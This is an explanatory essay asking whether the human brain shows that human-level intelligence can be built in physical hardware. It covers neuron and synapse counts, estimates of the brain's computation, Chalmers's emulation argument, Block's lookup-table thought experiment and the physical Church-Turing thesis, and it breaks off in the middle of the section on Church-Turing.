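# Does the human brain show that human-level intelligence can be built in physical hardware?

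## Neurons, synapses and the measurement of computation

The human brain is the standard example in arguments that a machine could have human-level intelligence. The reasoning is that the brain is a finite physical object that produces human intelligence, so matter in the right arrangement can produce it. Many people infer that engineers could build a machine that does the same, and some estimate how much computation the machine would need.

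An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence. Human-level intelligence is the ability to perform the cognitive tasks people can perform, about as well as they do. Only inputs and outputs count, so a machine that reads a description of a software problem and returns code that solves it has done the task, regardless of its internal process. The argument from the brain has several versions, some much stronger than others, but all start from the same few facts about brain tissue.

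### How one neuron affects another

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals of its own. Its branching extensions, called dendrites, receive signals, while a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away from the cell body and splits into terminals at its end. A synapse is a junction at which one neuron affects another, typically where an axon terminal of the sending cell comes very close to a dendrite of the receiving cell. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) describes how a signal crosses the gap between the two cells and regards the basic sequence as settled science.

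Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms, such as sodium and potassium, different on the two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Signals arriving at the dendrites open channels that let some of these atoms through, shifting the voltage. Excitatory inputs push it towards a threshold, and inhibitory inputs push it away. If the voltage reaches the threshold, a separate set of channels opens and more charge flows in, producing a brief jump in voltage called a spike.

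The spike travels down the axon to the terminals, where it lets calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs inside the terminal to merge with the membrane and release molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which opens channels and shifts that neuron's voltage.

The synaptic weight summarises the size and direction of this last shift. In an invented example, a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 units, and its four synapses have weights of +5, +4, +3 and −3. If spikes arrive through the three excitatory synapses at nearly the same time, the total is 12 and the neuron fires. If the inhibitory synapse is also active, the total is 9 and the neuron does not fire. In living tissue the weight is only an average, because release is partly random. The chance that a spike triggers a release ranges from less than 10% at some release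 sites to more than 90% at others.

Learning changes the weights. A synapse grows stronger or weaker over a range of timescales, depending on the past activity of the two cells it joins and on other factors. Neurons can also become more or less responsive to the same input, and the brain grows new synapses and loses old ones.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as an all-or-none logic device, which either fires or does not, and argued that networks of such devices can carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) places this work at the foundation of artificial intelligence. This picture of the neuron is simplified, and Carlsmith lists several things that the basic sequence omits: chemicals that diffuse widely and alter whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, and possible contributions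 from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. There is also some evidence that what passes through a synapse depends on more than whether the neuron fires. Experts disagree about how much of this a computer model would have to include, which is a large part of why estimates of the brain's computation differ.

### How many neurons there are

The human brain is usually said to contain 100 billion neurons. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) reports a count of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion in the adult male brain, which rounds up to 100 billion, but that figure was in use long before anyone had made such a count. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists from 2007. Most believed the number was already known to be about 100 billion, but none could name an original source. Adding up older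 counts of separate regions gave about 85 billion or more than 120 billion, depending on the counts used.

Neurons are hard to count because they are packed much more densely in some regions than in others, so a count from a few thin slices does not scale up reliably to the whole brain. To avoid this problem, Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cut each brain into cerebral cortex, cerebellum and the rest, and ground the pieces in a detergent solution that broke up the cells but left their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly through it, and stained the DNA. Then they counted the nuclei in a small measured volume under a microscope and scaled the count up to the total volume to estimate the number of cells. To find what fraction of the cells were neurons, they used an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. The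 process took four to six weeks per brain.

Azevedo and colleagues counted the neurons in four brains, from men who had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 without cognitive impairment. The counts ranged from 78.8 to 95.4 billion. These totals are slightly low because the antibody misses a few types of neuron, which they judge to be insignificant in number, and because they left out the lowest part of the brainstem. They kept the 71-year-old's brain in the sample because its cell count was similar to the others, so the spread among the four brains, ± 8.1 billion, is a poor guide to how much people vary.

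Alain Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, objects in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that four brains cannot support such an exact average. He used the standard formula for the uncertainty of a mean, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size (here 8.1 billion / 2) and multiplies the result by a factor that is large for small samples (3.18 for four brains). The margin is about 13 billion either way, so the data are compatible with a true male average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons.

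Goriely found only one other whole-brain count. A group led by Roberto Lent, also a leader of the 2009 study, used the same technique on five women who had died between the ages of 71 and 84. It found an average of 67 billion neurons, with a 95% interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women is below the lowest among the men, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up in proportion to weight would bring it to about 79 billion, but Goriely saw no clear relation between weight and number of neurons among the five brains. He concludes that we don't know how many neurons the human brain has.

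In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends the original figure, stresses the difficulty of this work on postmortem brains, and recommends using the number cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld, a specialist in cell counting, also replied. According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, he grants that brains vary but maintains that rough estimates are still worth having. The difficulty of the work explains why the samples are small but does not narrow the interval, and Goriely seems to be right about the statistics.

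The dispute matters very little for estimates of the brain's computation. The lowest average compatible with the two studies is about 61 billion neurons and the highest is about 99 billion, a difference of a factor of 1.6. Other quantities used to estimate computation are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so rounding to 100 billion neurons adds comparatively little error.

The location of neurons may matter more than their number. Azevedo and colleagues found 80% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up only a tenth of its mass. The cerebral cortex held 16 billion, or 19%, but that number is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies whose individual counts for the cortex range from about 7 to 32 billion. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) argues that the cerebellum is largely irrelevant to having a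 mind, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. On that view, thinking could require only a tenth of the brain, possibly less. The dismissal of the cerebellum is less secure than the evidence from people with one hemisphere. Herculano-Houzel reports that the numbers of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum rise together across mammal species, as one would expect if the two worked together.

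In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues used the proportions found in other primates to calculate that a primate brain weighing as much as a human's should have about 94 billion neurons. They counted slightly fewer in the human brain. In its cell numbers, the human brain is therefore an ordinary large primate brain, though cell counts don't measure its wiring. Whatever sets human intelligence apart does not depend on an exceptional number of neurons for the brain's size.

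### Synapses, firing rates and power

A neuron has on average between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain has about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) in total. Synapses are harder to count than cells because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

Synapse density provides a rough check on the total. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex. In the brains that Azevedo and colleagues measured, the cortical grey matter weighed about 630 grams, which is roughly 600,000 cubic millimetres. Multiplying density by volume gives about 4 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex alone, well within the usual range.

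Firing rates are less certain still. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals suggest that they usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These recordings may overstate the average rate, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the many that are nearly silent. Estimates of the brain's computation depend on the average rate because it determines how many signals cross the synapses each second.

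Energy use provides a separate check on firing rates, because every spike uses energy. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts according to *Hostages* (2026), a comparison of machines with human thinking, and on 15 to 25 watts according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the brain at about 2% of body mass and 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex fire on average 0.16 times a second. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives this kind of evidence more weight than direct recordings and settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

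### What FLOP/s measures

Most comparisons of a brain with a computer require a unit of computation, and Carlsmith uses the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as digits multiplied by a power of some base, much like scientific notation. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers, such as 3.2 × 10^4 and 1.5 × 10^2, is one FLOP. To multiply each of three inputs by its own weight and add up the results, a computer performs three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOPs. If it repeats this a hundred times a second, it runs at 500 FLOP/s.

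FLOPs measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. Carlsmith mentions ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. A computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s could classify a hundred pictures a second with the trained network, but would have needed nearly four months to train it.

Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to store numbers and move them to the right place in time, because even a fast processor does nothing useful while it waits for data. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he had no room to store the synaptic weights, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. As Carlsmith understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in this kind of work.

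Carlsmith concentrates on floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), mainly because a colleague's study of the cost of training AI systems needed a figure in that unit. He assumes that memory and communication are adequate but not absurdly plentiful. He limits them because a computer with unlimited memory could store the correct response to every possible input and would need almost no arithmetic. Because adequate memory and communication are assumed, a figure in FLOP/s cannot by itself establish that any particular computer could match a brain.

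An estimate of the brain's computation in FLOPs describes the arithmetic that a computer would need to perform the same tasks. It does not imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic, just as measuring a weather forecast in FLOPs does not imply that the atmosphere does. The brain has no central clock, its signals are noisy, and it keeps memory and processing in the same place, whereas ordinary computers separate them. These differences can increase the computation needed to imitate a brain on a conventional machine, but they do not make the question meaningless. The estimates do assume that some amount of arithmetic would be enough for everything the brain does on cognitive tasks. Carlsmith does not defend this assumption and notes that some people dispute it.

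## What the brain's existence is said to prove

People who call the brain an existence proof draw different conclusions from it. The most cautious is that matter can be intelligent, and the boldest is that engineers will soon build a machine as intelligent as a person. Three other conclusions fall between these, and each requires a premise that the more cautious ones don't.

| Conclusion | Premise it adds |
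|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence is physically possible | Physical processes in the brain produce human intelligence |
| Some artefact could have it | What matters is how the material works, and not that it grew inside an animal |
| A digital computer of feasible size could have it | Computation can reproduce what the brain does on cognitive tasks, at a cost people could pay |
| Engineers could find the design | A search with the time, data and computation available to people would reach a working design |
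| Engineers will find it soon | Little work remains, and people will go on doing it |

The step from a natural brain to an artefact is fairly small. If a laboratory built an exact copy of a natural brain, cell by cell, the copy would be an artefact, and it is hard to see why it should be less capable. But it would consist of living neurons, so we would learn nothing from it about silicon chips. A digital computer must use arithmetic to do what neurons do with chemistry and voltage, and whether it can is a separate question.

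Findability is the further question of whether engineers can discover a working design with the resources they have, as opposed to whether one exists. A safe with a 20-digit code has a code that opens it, but someone trying one per second would need about three trillion years to try every possibility.

The phrase "known physical hardware" can hide the gap between these conclusions because it has two meanings. It can mean hardware that obeys the known laws of physics, which the brain does as far as anyone can tell. It can also mean hardware that people know how to build, which does not include the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence at present is biological reproduction. People do know how to build processor chips, but brains are not chips, so moving from the first meaning to the second assumes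 without argument that what is physically possible is also possible on our computers.

Demis Hassabis claims less for the brain than his phrase about an existence proof might suggest. In his conversation with James Manyika, he defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the brain as his reference point because it is the only known case, and he says nobody will know for sure that a system is AGI until it matches everything the brain's architecture is known to do. These claims about the brain are not a forecast. He expects today's large models to be part of any future AGI but leaves open whether making them bigger would be enough. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. That assessment could change with the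 next generation of models without affecting the strength of the existence proof.

### What birds showed about flight

Flight is the favourite comparison, partly because its eventual success is well known. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* reproduces a 1909 legal deposition in which Wilbur Wright recalled that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and his brother came to doubt that it was impossible because thousands of creatures with very different bodies, including insects, reptiles, birds and mammals, were flying every day.

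This was a good argument, and the variety of flying animals made it stronger. Bats fly without feathers and beetles fly without bones, so flight probably does not depend on either. The argument from the brain lacks this support because only one living species has human-level intelligence. We cannot compare several cases to see which features they share and which are accidents of human biology.

Birds were a much poorer guide to how much power a flying machine would need. Leonardo da Vinci noticed that large birds use only a small part of their strength to stay in the air, and concluded that human muscles would be enough for a person to fly. Giovanni Borelli, who studied animal movement in the seventeenth century, concluded the opposite. *Early Experiments*, a chapter from an old history of aeronautics, describes both views. The dispute ended in 1977, when the *Gossamer Condor*, a 70-pound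 craft of aluminium and plastic designed by Paul MacCready, flew a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. It won a prize for the first controlled and sustained human-powered flight, according to Popular Science. Leonardo was right that human muscles could be enough, but the machine needed materials that did not exist for more than four centuries after him, so Borelli was right about any machine his contemporaries could have made.

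Birds did not show how to design an aeroplane either. In May 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for help with his research, in a letter printed in *Information, Please*. He called human flight a question of knowledge and skill, and birds the best-trained gymnasts in the world. A year later he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that the soaring buzzard demonstrated the value of skill and "the partial needlessness of motors". In the same letter, reproduced in *Afflicted with the Belief*, he added that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to equal nature's machinery. Control turned out to be as important as he thought, but the aeroplane that he and his brother flew in 1903 had an engine, two propellers and wings that did not flap.

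The aeroplane comparison helps believers in machine intelligence most by showing that a machine can fly without being built like a bird. Most current AI systems run on artificial neural networks, which are layers of arithmetic. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". He is right, but this difference doesn't rule out intelligent machines, just as a lack of feathers didn't rule out aeroplanes. An objector has to name something the brain has and the machine lacks, and then show that the task requires it.

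Flight is also a convenient example because people achieved it. The Sun proves that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but it confines its fuel with the gravity of an enormous mass, and engineers have to find another way. They have been trying since the 1950s and do not yet have a commercial power station. An observer in 1890 with only birds and the Sun as evidence could not have known that engineers would have a useful imitation of birds within twenty years but still none of the Sun after more than a century. The difference was due to the state of engines, magnets and materials, which observing birds and the Sun could not reveal.

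### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers gives the argument from the brain in a form that makes its premises easy to inspect. An emulation, in his sense, is a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
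2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that prevent intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or lack of interest.

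Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ in the body seems to be one. A critic could deny that the brain is one too by holding that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that no artefact could supply it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, which makes his judgment useful here, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

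The argument depends most on the premise about our capacity to emulate the brain, and the support for that premise is uneven. Chalmers first argues from physics that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, so it can emulate any machine by simulating the microscopic processes inside it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published replies to his paper, and Awret (2012) noted two objections in an *Introduction* to them. The philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denied that such close simulation is possible, and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational.

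Even if they are wrong, the argument from physics doesn't limit how large the computer would have to be. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every elementary particle in the body, and concedes that perhaps no computer could ever do it. A practical emulation would have to leave out nearly all of that detail. So the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain within centuries assumes that a much coarser simulation is good enough. It also depends on Chalmers's other support, that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The assumption is reasonable, but it extrapolates from the progress of science, and the brain's existence does not establish it.

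Chalmers's answer to another group of critics weakens the conclusion. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that human mathematicians can do something no computation can. Hubert Dreyfus argued that thinking is not a matter of following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that an artificial intelligence does not have to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If Penrose is right that the brain uses some exotic quantum process, then engineers could build a device that uses it too. This reply preserves the conclusion that some artefact could be intelligent, but it gives up the claim that a digital computer could be, which is what most people who cite the brain care about.

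The emulation argument, unlike the flight analogy, avoids much of the problem of findability, because people who could copy a working brain in enough detail would not need to understand why it works. Even so, Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half. His companion argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight.

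### Whether human intelligence is general

Hassabis calls the brain a proof of *general* intelligence, but several researchers deny that human intelligence is general. Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test. Software has estimated what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, and has predicted age, sex and smoking habits from photographs of the retina. Yampolskiy doubts that any unaided human could learn to do either.

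He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In the thought experiment, a surgeon cuts these fibres in a newborn and reconnects them in a random but fixed order, so that neighbouring points in the image no longer reach neighbouring places in the brain. All the information still gets through, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has done the experiment, but the prediction seems plausible because the visual cortex has mostly short-range connections and relies on neighbouring signals being related. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit does not depend on the order of its inputs, so it would learn equally well from the scrambled version.

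In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis grants that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argues that the brain is an approximate Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory) and so could in theory learn anything computable. He also finds it more remarkable that humans invented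 chess than that they play it imperfectly.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that it would make little difference if it were, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

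Their argument is stronger on this point. It takes very little to be an approximate Turing machine. A home computer from 1982 is one, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is much stronger evidence of what is special about people, and it does not depend on Turing machines.

None of this weakens the existence proof much. Both sides agree on what people can do, and human-level intelligence means the ability to do those things. Even if human abilities are a specialised collection, the brain proves that matter can have them, and they are enough to practise medicine or write software. The example does not show that any machine or brain could learn everything.

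### Why the size of the machine matters

In one sense it is trivially true that a computer could converse like a person. Block showed this by describing a machine that does no reasoning. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers writes out every such conversation in which one party's lines are all sensible, and stores them. When a person types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on, so it would give a sensible answer to anything the person typed.

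The table would have too many entries to build. Block considers a rough estimate in which 10^15 different twenty-word sentences make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, whereas the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculated the size more carefully. He limited each remark to 500 characters, drawn mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, and found about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks for a single turn. The smallest volume that physicists usually consider meaningful is a cube one Planck length (about 10^-35 metres) on each side, and the observable universe contains about 2 × 10^185 of them. A table with one entry in every such cube could hold only a tiny fraction of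 the possible opening remarks. McDermott estimates that the table for fifty exchanges would need about 10^17,500 entries. Multiplying out his figure for one turn gives something nearer 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't matter here.

A brain can hold the same conversation with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue. It can continue for a second hour without growing, whereas doubling the length of the conversation squares the size of the table. The brain therefore does not store a separate answer for every possible conversation history.

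Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the table to sort good objections to machine intelligence from bad ones. He assumes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits, a generous limit, before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table covering every such exchange is finite, and a computer can in principle follow any finite table. A critic who says that no program of any size could produce human conversation is therefore mistaken. The critic could still argue that any such program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the table is about as efficient as a program can be. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, but he also thinks that mathematicians are nowhere near being able to prove or disprove it.

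The brain's example is most useful against that claim, because it shows that at least one physical process produces human conversation without exponential growth. If a computer can simulate that process with a reasonable amount of computation, then an efficient program exists as well. But if the brain relied on physics that took an infeasible amount of computation to simulate, it could be compact and still have no compact digital equivalent. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with another possibility, that an efficient program might exist but finding it might take exponential resources. In that case a digital computer of feasible size could have human-level intelligence, but nobody would ever manage to program one.

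The claim that a computer could match the brain's task performance is of very little use without an estimate of how much computation that would take. Estimates of the brain's computation are meant to give an amount that would be enough, though less might also be enough.

### Performance and having a mind

Block invented his table to show that behaving intelligently is different from being intelligent, by which he means possessing thought or reason. His machine gives sensible answers to everything, but in his view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly on both boards, but this is no evidence that he can play chess. Block's argument is about what intelligence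 is, so it requires only that the table be conceivable, not that anyone could build it.

He suspects that some simulations of a brain would have the same defect. Suppose a robot has your body, but in place of your brain it has a small person who understands only Chinese and has a manual, also in Chinese, describing your psychological mechanisms. Someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The person inside receives a description of the sounds, uses the manual to work out what sounds you would make in reply, and has the robot say "Heraclitus". The robot answers as you would, but the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer.

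John Searle had used a similar example in 1980 to argue that a program could pass for an intelligent speaker without understanding anything. In the better-known version, usually called the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. Searle draws a broader conclusion than Block, that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, depending on how their internal states cause one another. A detailed emulation might therefore satisfy Block, but it would not satisfy Searle. According to Aaronson, Searle has made clear that if his best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person.

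Some philosophers think that even the table should not be dismissed as mindless. McDermott points out that nobody has to write its entries by hand. A computer could use a program that models a human mind to work out in advance what the model would say in every situation, then store the results. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, much as programmers often speed up software by storing answers instead of recalculating them. He argues that if the model had a mind, we cannot simply assume that the table lacks one. One natural answer is that any thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table, and that looking up the result afterwards is no more thinking than reading out an old letter is writing it. Another published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine is not intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather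 than its internal processes.

Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind, but his argument from the brain does not rely on this. He stipulates that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is only a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that produces the outputs of a brilliant scientist will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. To answer critics who say that there is no such thing as intelligence, or no single thing, he restates his arguments in terms of specific cognitive capacities, such as the ability to write programs, which one can compare between systems without using the word "intelligence".

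Chalmers's stipulation is legitimate. If the question is whether a machine could do the cognitive tasks that people do, Searle's and Block's objections do not apply, since both are willing to suppose that it could. But the brain is matter that thinks and feels as well as performing these tasks, and someone who accepts the stipulation can infer from it only that a machine could perform them. According to the podcast Mindscape's introduction to its interview with Block, he still maintains that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs, and most people do not judge language models to be conscious, even though the models now imitate human conversation extremely well.

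The stipulation also makes Block's table count as intelligent, since any machine that always behaves intelligently is now intelligent by definition. Requiring the machine to be of feasible size excludes the table, which Block wanted to exclude with a condition on internal processes. The size requirement does not exclude a compact program that passes every test and understands nothing, if such a program is possible.

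### A brain with a body, a childhood and a culture

Every brain known to display human-level intelligence has belonged to a body, and its owner has grown up among other people and learned a language that earlier generations developed. Strictly speaking, the existence proof covers this whole arrangement, and it takes further argument to show that the brain is the part that matters.

Francis Heylighen, one of the researchers who replied to Chalmers, thinks, according to Awret, that the brain does not just process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. He rejects scenarios in which a brain thinks normally while floating in a vat of nutrients. He expects an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable, and he doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years.

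Block argues that brains in vats and paralysed people keep the capacity to respond intelligently and lack only the means to exercise it. He makes this point for a different purpose, but it suggests a reply. Brains in vats are imaginary, but many paralysed people reason perfectly well, which is good evidence that an adult does not need to move in order to think. It is weaker evidence about how the ability to think develops, since people paralysed in adult life had already spent years handling objects and walking around, and their brains still receive signals from a living body.

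A better reply is that engineers can give the machine a body by attaching cameras, microphones and arms to a computer. If intelligence requires acting in a physical environment, they will have to do this, which makes the project bigger but not impossible. Heylighen's point about the senses would then be an objection to the claim that engineers can find a good enough design, but not to the claim that some artefact could have human-level intelligence. The objection is strongest against people who treat the brain as a computer that only happens to be in a body, and assume that a machine with equal processing power would need nothing else.

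In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language model has in training. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. A rough calculation shows why his estimate of the child's data is plausible. Four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, or 6 × 10^7 seconds. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carried one byte per second (a figure chosen only for illustration), the total would be about 10^14 bytes.

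However, children born blind grow up with normal intelligence without sight, which supplied nearly all the bytes in the calculation, so that much visual data cannot be necessary. He himself says that blind children get their data through touch, and perhaps some contact with the physical world is necessary. That would be a reason to train machines on video or through robots, but not a reason to think that machines cannot learn what children learn.

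Culture is harder to fit into the argument, because much of what we call human intelligence depends on it. Hassabis marvels that minds which evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method, then telescopes, jets and computers. But people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without inventing any of those things. A person raised without access to writing, schools or other people's discoveries could not do a physicist's job, and would struggle with most of the cognitive tasks employers now pay for.

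Hassabis's proposed test of creativity has the same feature. He suggests training an AI system only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is demanding, but it gives the machine everything physicists had published by 1910, much as Einstein's education gave it to him. The economist Robin Hanson, another of Chalmers's commentators, argues that to predict an intelligence explosion we should measure collective achievements, not the powers of individual systems.

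Societies are physical too, so none of this threatens the conclusion that human-level intelligence is physically possible. But an estimate of the computation a brain performs each second leaves out the computation needed to train that brain over a twenty-year upbringing, which lasts about 6 × 10^8 seconds. It also leaves out the work of earlier brains whose discoveries the upbringing passes on. A machine can learn many of those discoveries easily by reading, as a student does, so omitting the earlier work matters little for matching what an educated person can already do. It matters much more for matching humanity's progress from hunting and gathering to general relativity, because no single brain has ever made that progress.

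## Whether everything a brain does can be computed

Carlsmith assumes that enough arithmetic could match the brain. The usual defence of this assumption, which resembles Chalmers's argument from physics, is that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, as closely as desired. This claim is called the physical Church-Turing thesis. It is easy to confuse with the original Church-Turing thesis, a much safer claim about what people can calculate on paper.

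### Two theses with one name

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules. The person has pencil, paper, unlimited time and a finite list of exact instructions that take no insight or ingenuity to follow. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything this person can.

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. A computer can run the program and wait, but a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. No program gives the right answer in every case, so mathematicians call the problem uncomputable.

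The original Church-Turing thesis is about what a person following written instructions can compute, so it does not establish whether a brain's activity can be computed. John Searle overlooked this in 1992, when he wrote that a computer simulation of the brain was trivially possible given Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) objects that Church's and Turing's arguments for their thesis do not support any claim about simulating physical systems.

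In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) stated a physical version of the Church-Turing principle. Under this version, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. A perfect simulation gives every result with the same probability as the original, so no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell them apart. An ordinary digital computer cannot perfectly simulate even a pendulum that obeys classical physics, because the pendulum can start from any of a continuum of positions, most of which cannot be entered exactly. Deutsch therefore replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer.

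Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, give a weaker version, which requires only that a Turing machine can simulate a physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is the version that matters for brains, because doing the tasks that people do doesn't require a perfect copy of one person's behaviour.

Deutsch regards his principle as a claim about nature that observation could undermine. A pocket calculator works because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add and multiply. Different laws could, without contradiction, also allow a device that solves the halting problem.

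### From a finite brain to a simulation

The inference from the brain to a computer runs as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system as closely as desired.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain would perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.
4. Therefore, a computer with enough time and memory could perform those tasks as well as the brain does.

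The evidence that the brain is a finite physical system is about as strong as the evidence for anything in biology. The claim that a Turing machine can simulate any such system is a conjecture, which mathematicians and physicists have proved only under certain assumptions about the physical world.

Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, published the first theorem of this kind in 1980. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) restates it for a space divided into equal cubes. Each cube has a finite number of possible states, and its state after one time step depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The same laws hold everywhere and at all times, and at the start everything outside some finite region is inactive.

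If each cube has two possible states, a cube and its 26 neighbours have 2^27 possible combinations of states, or about 134 million. A table with one row for each combination can list the cube's next state. A computer can therefore work out the state of such a world at any future time step by applying the table repeatedly to every active cube and its surroundings, one time step at a time.

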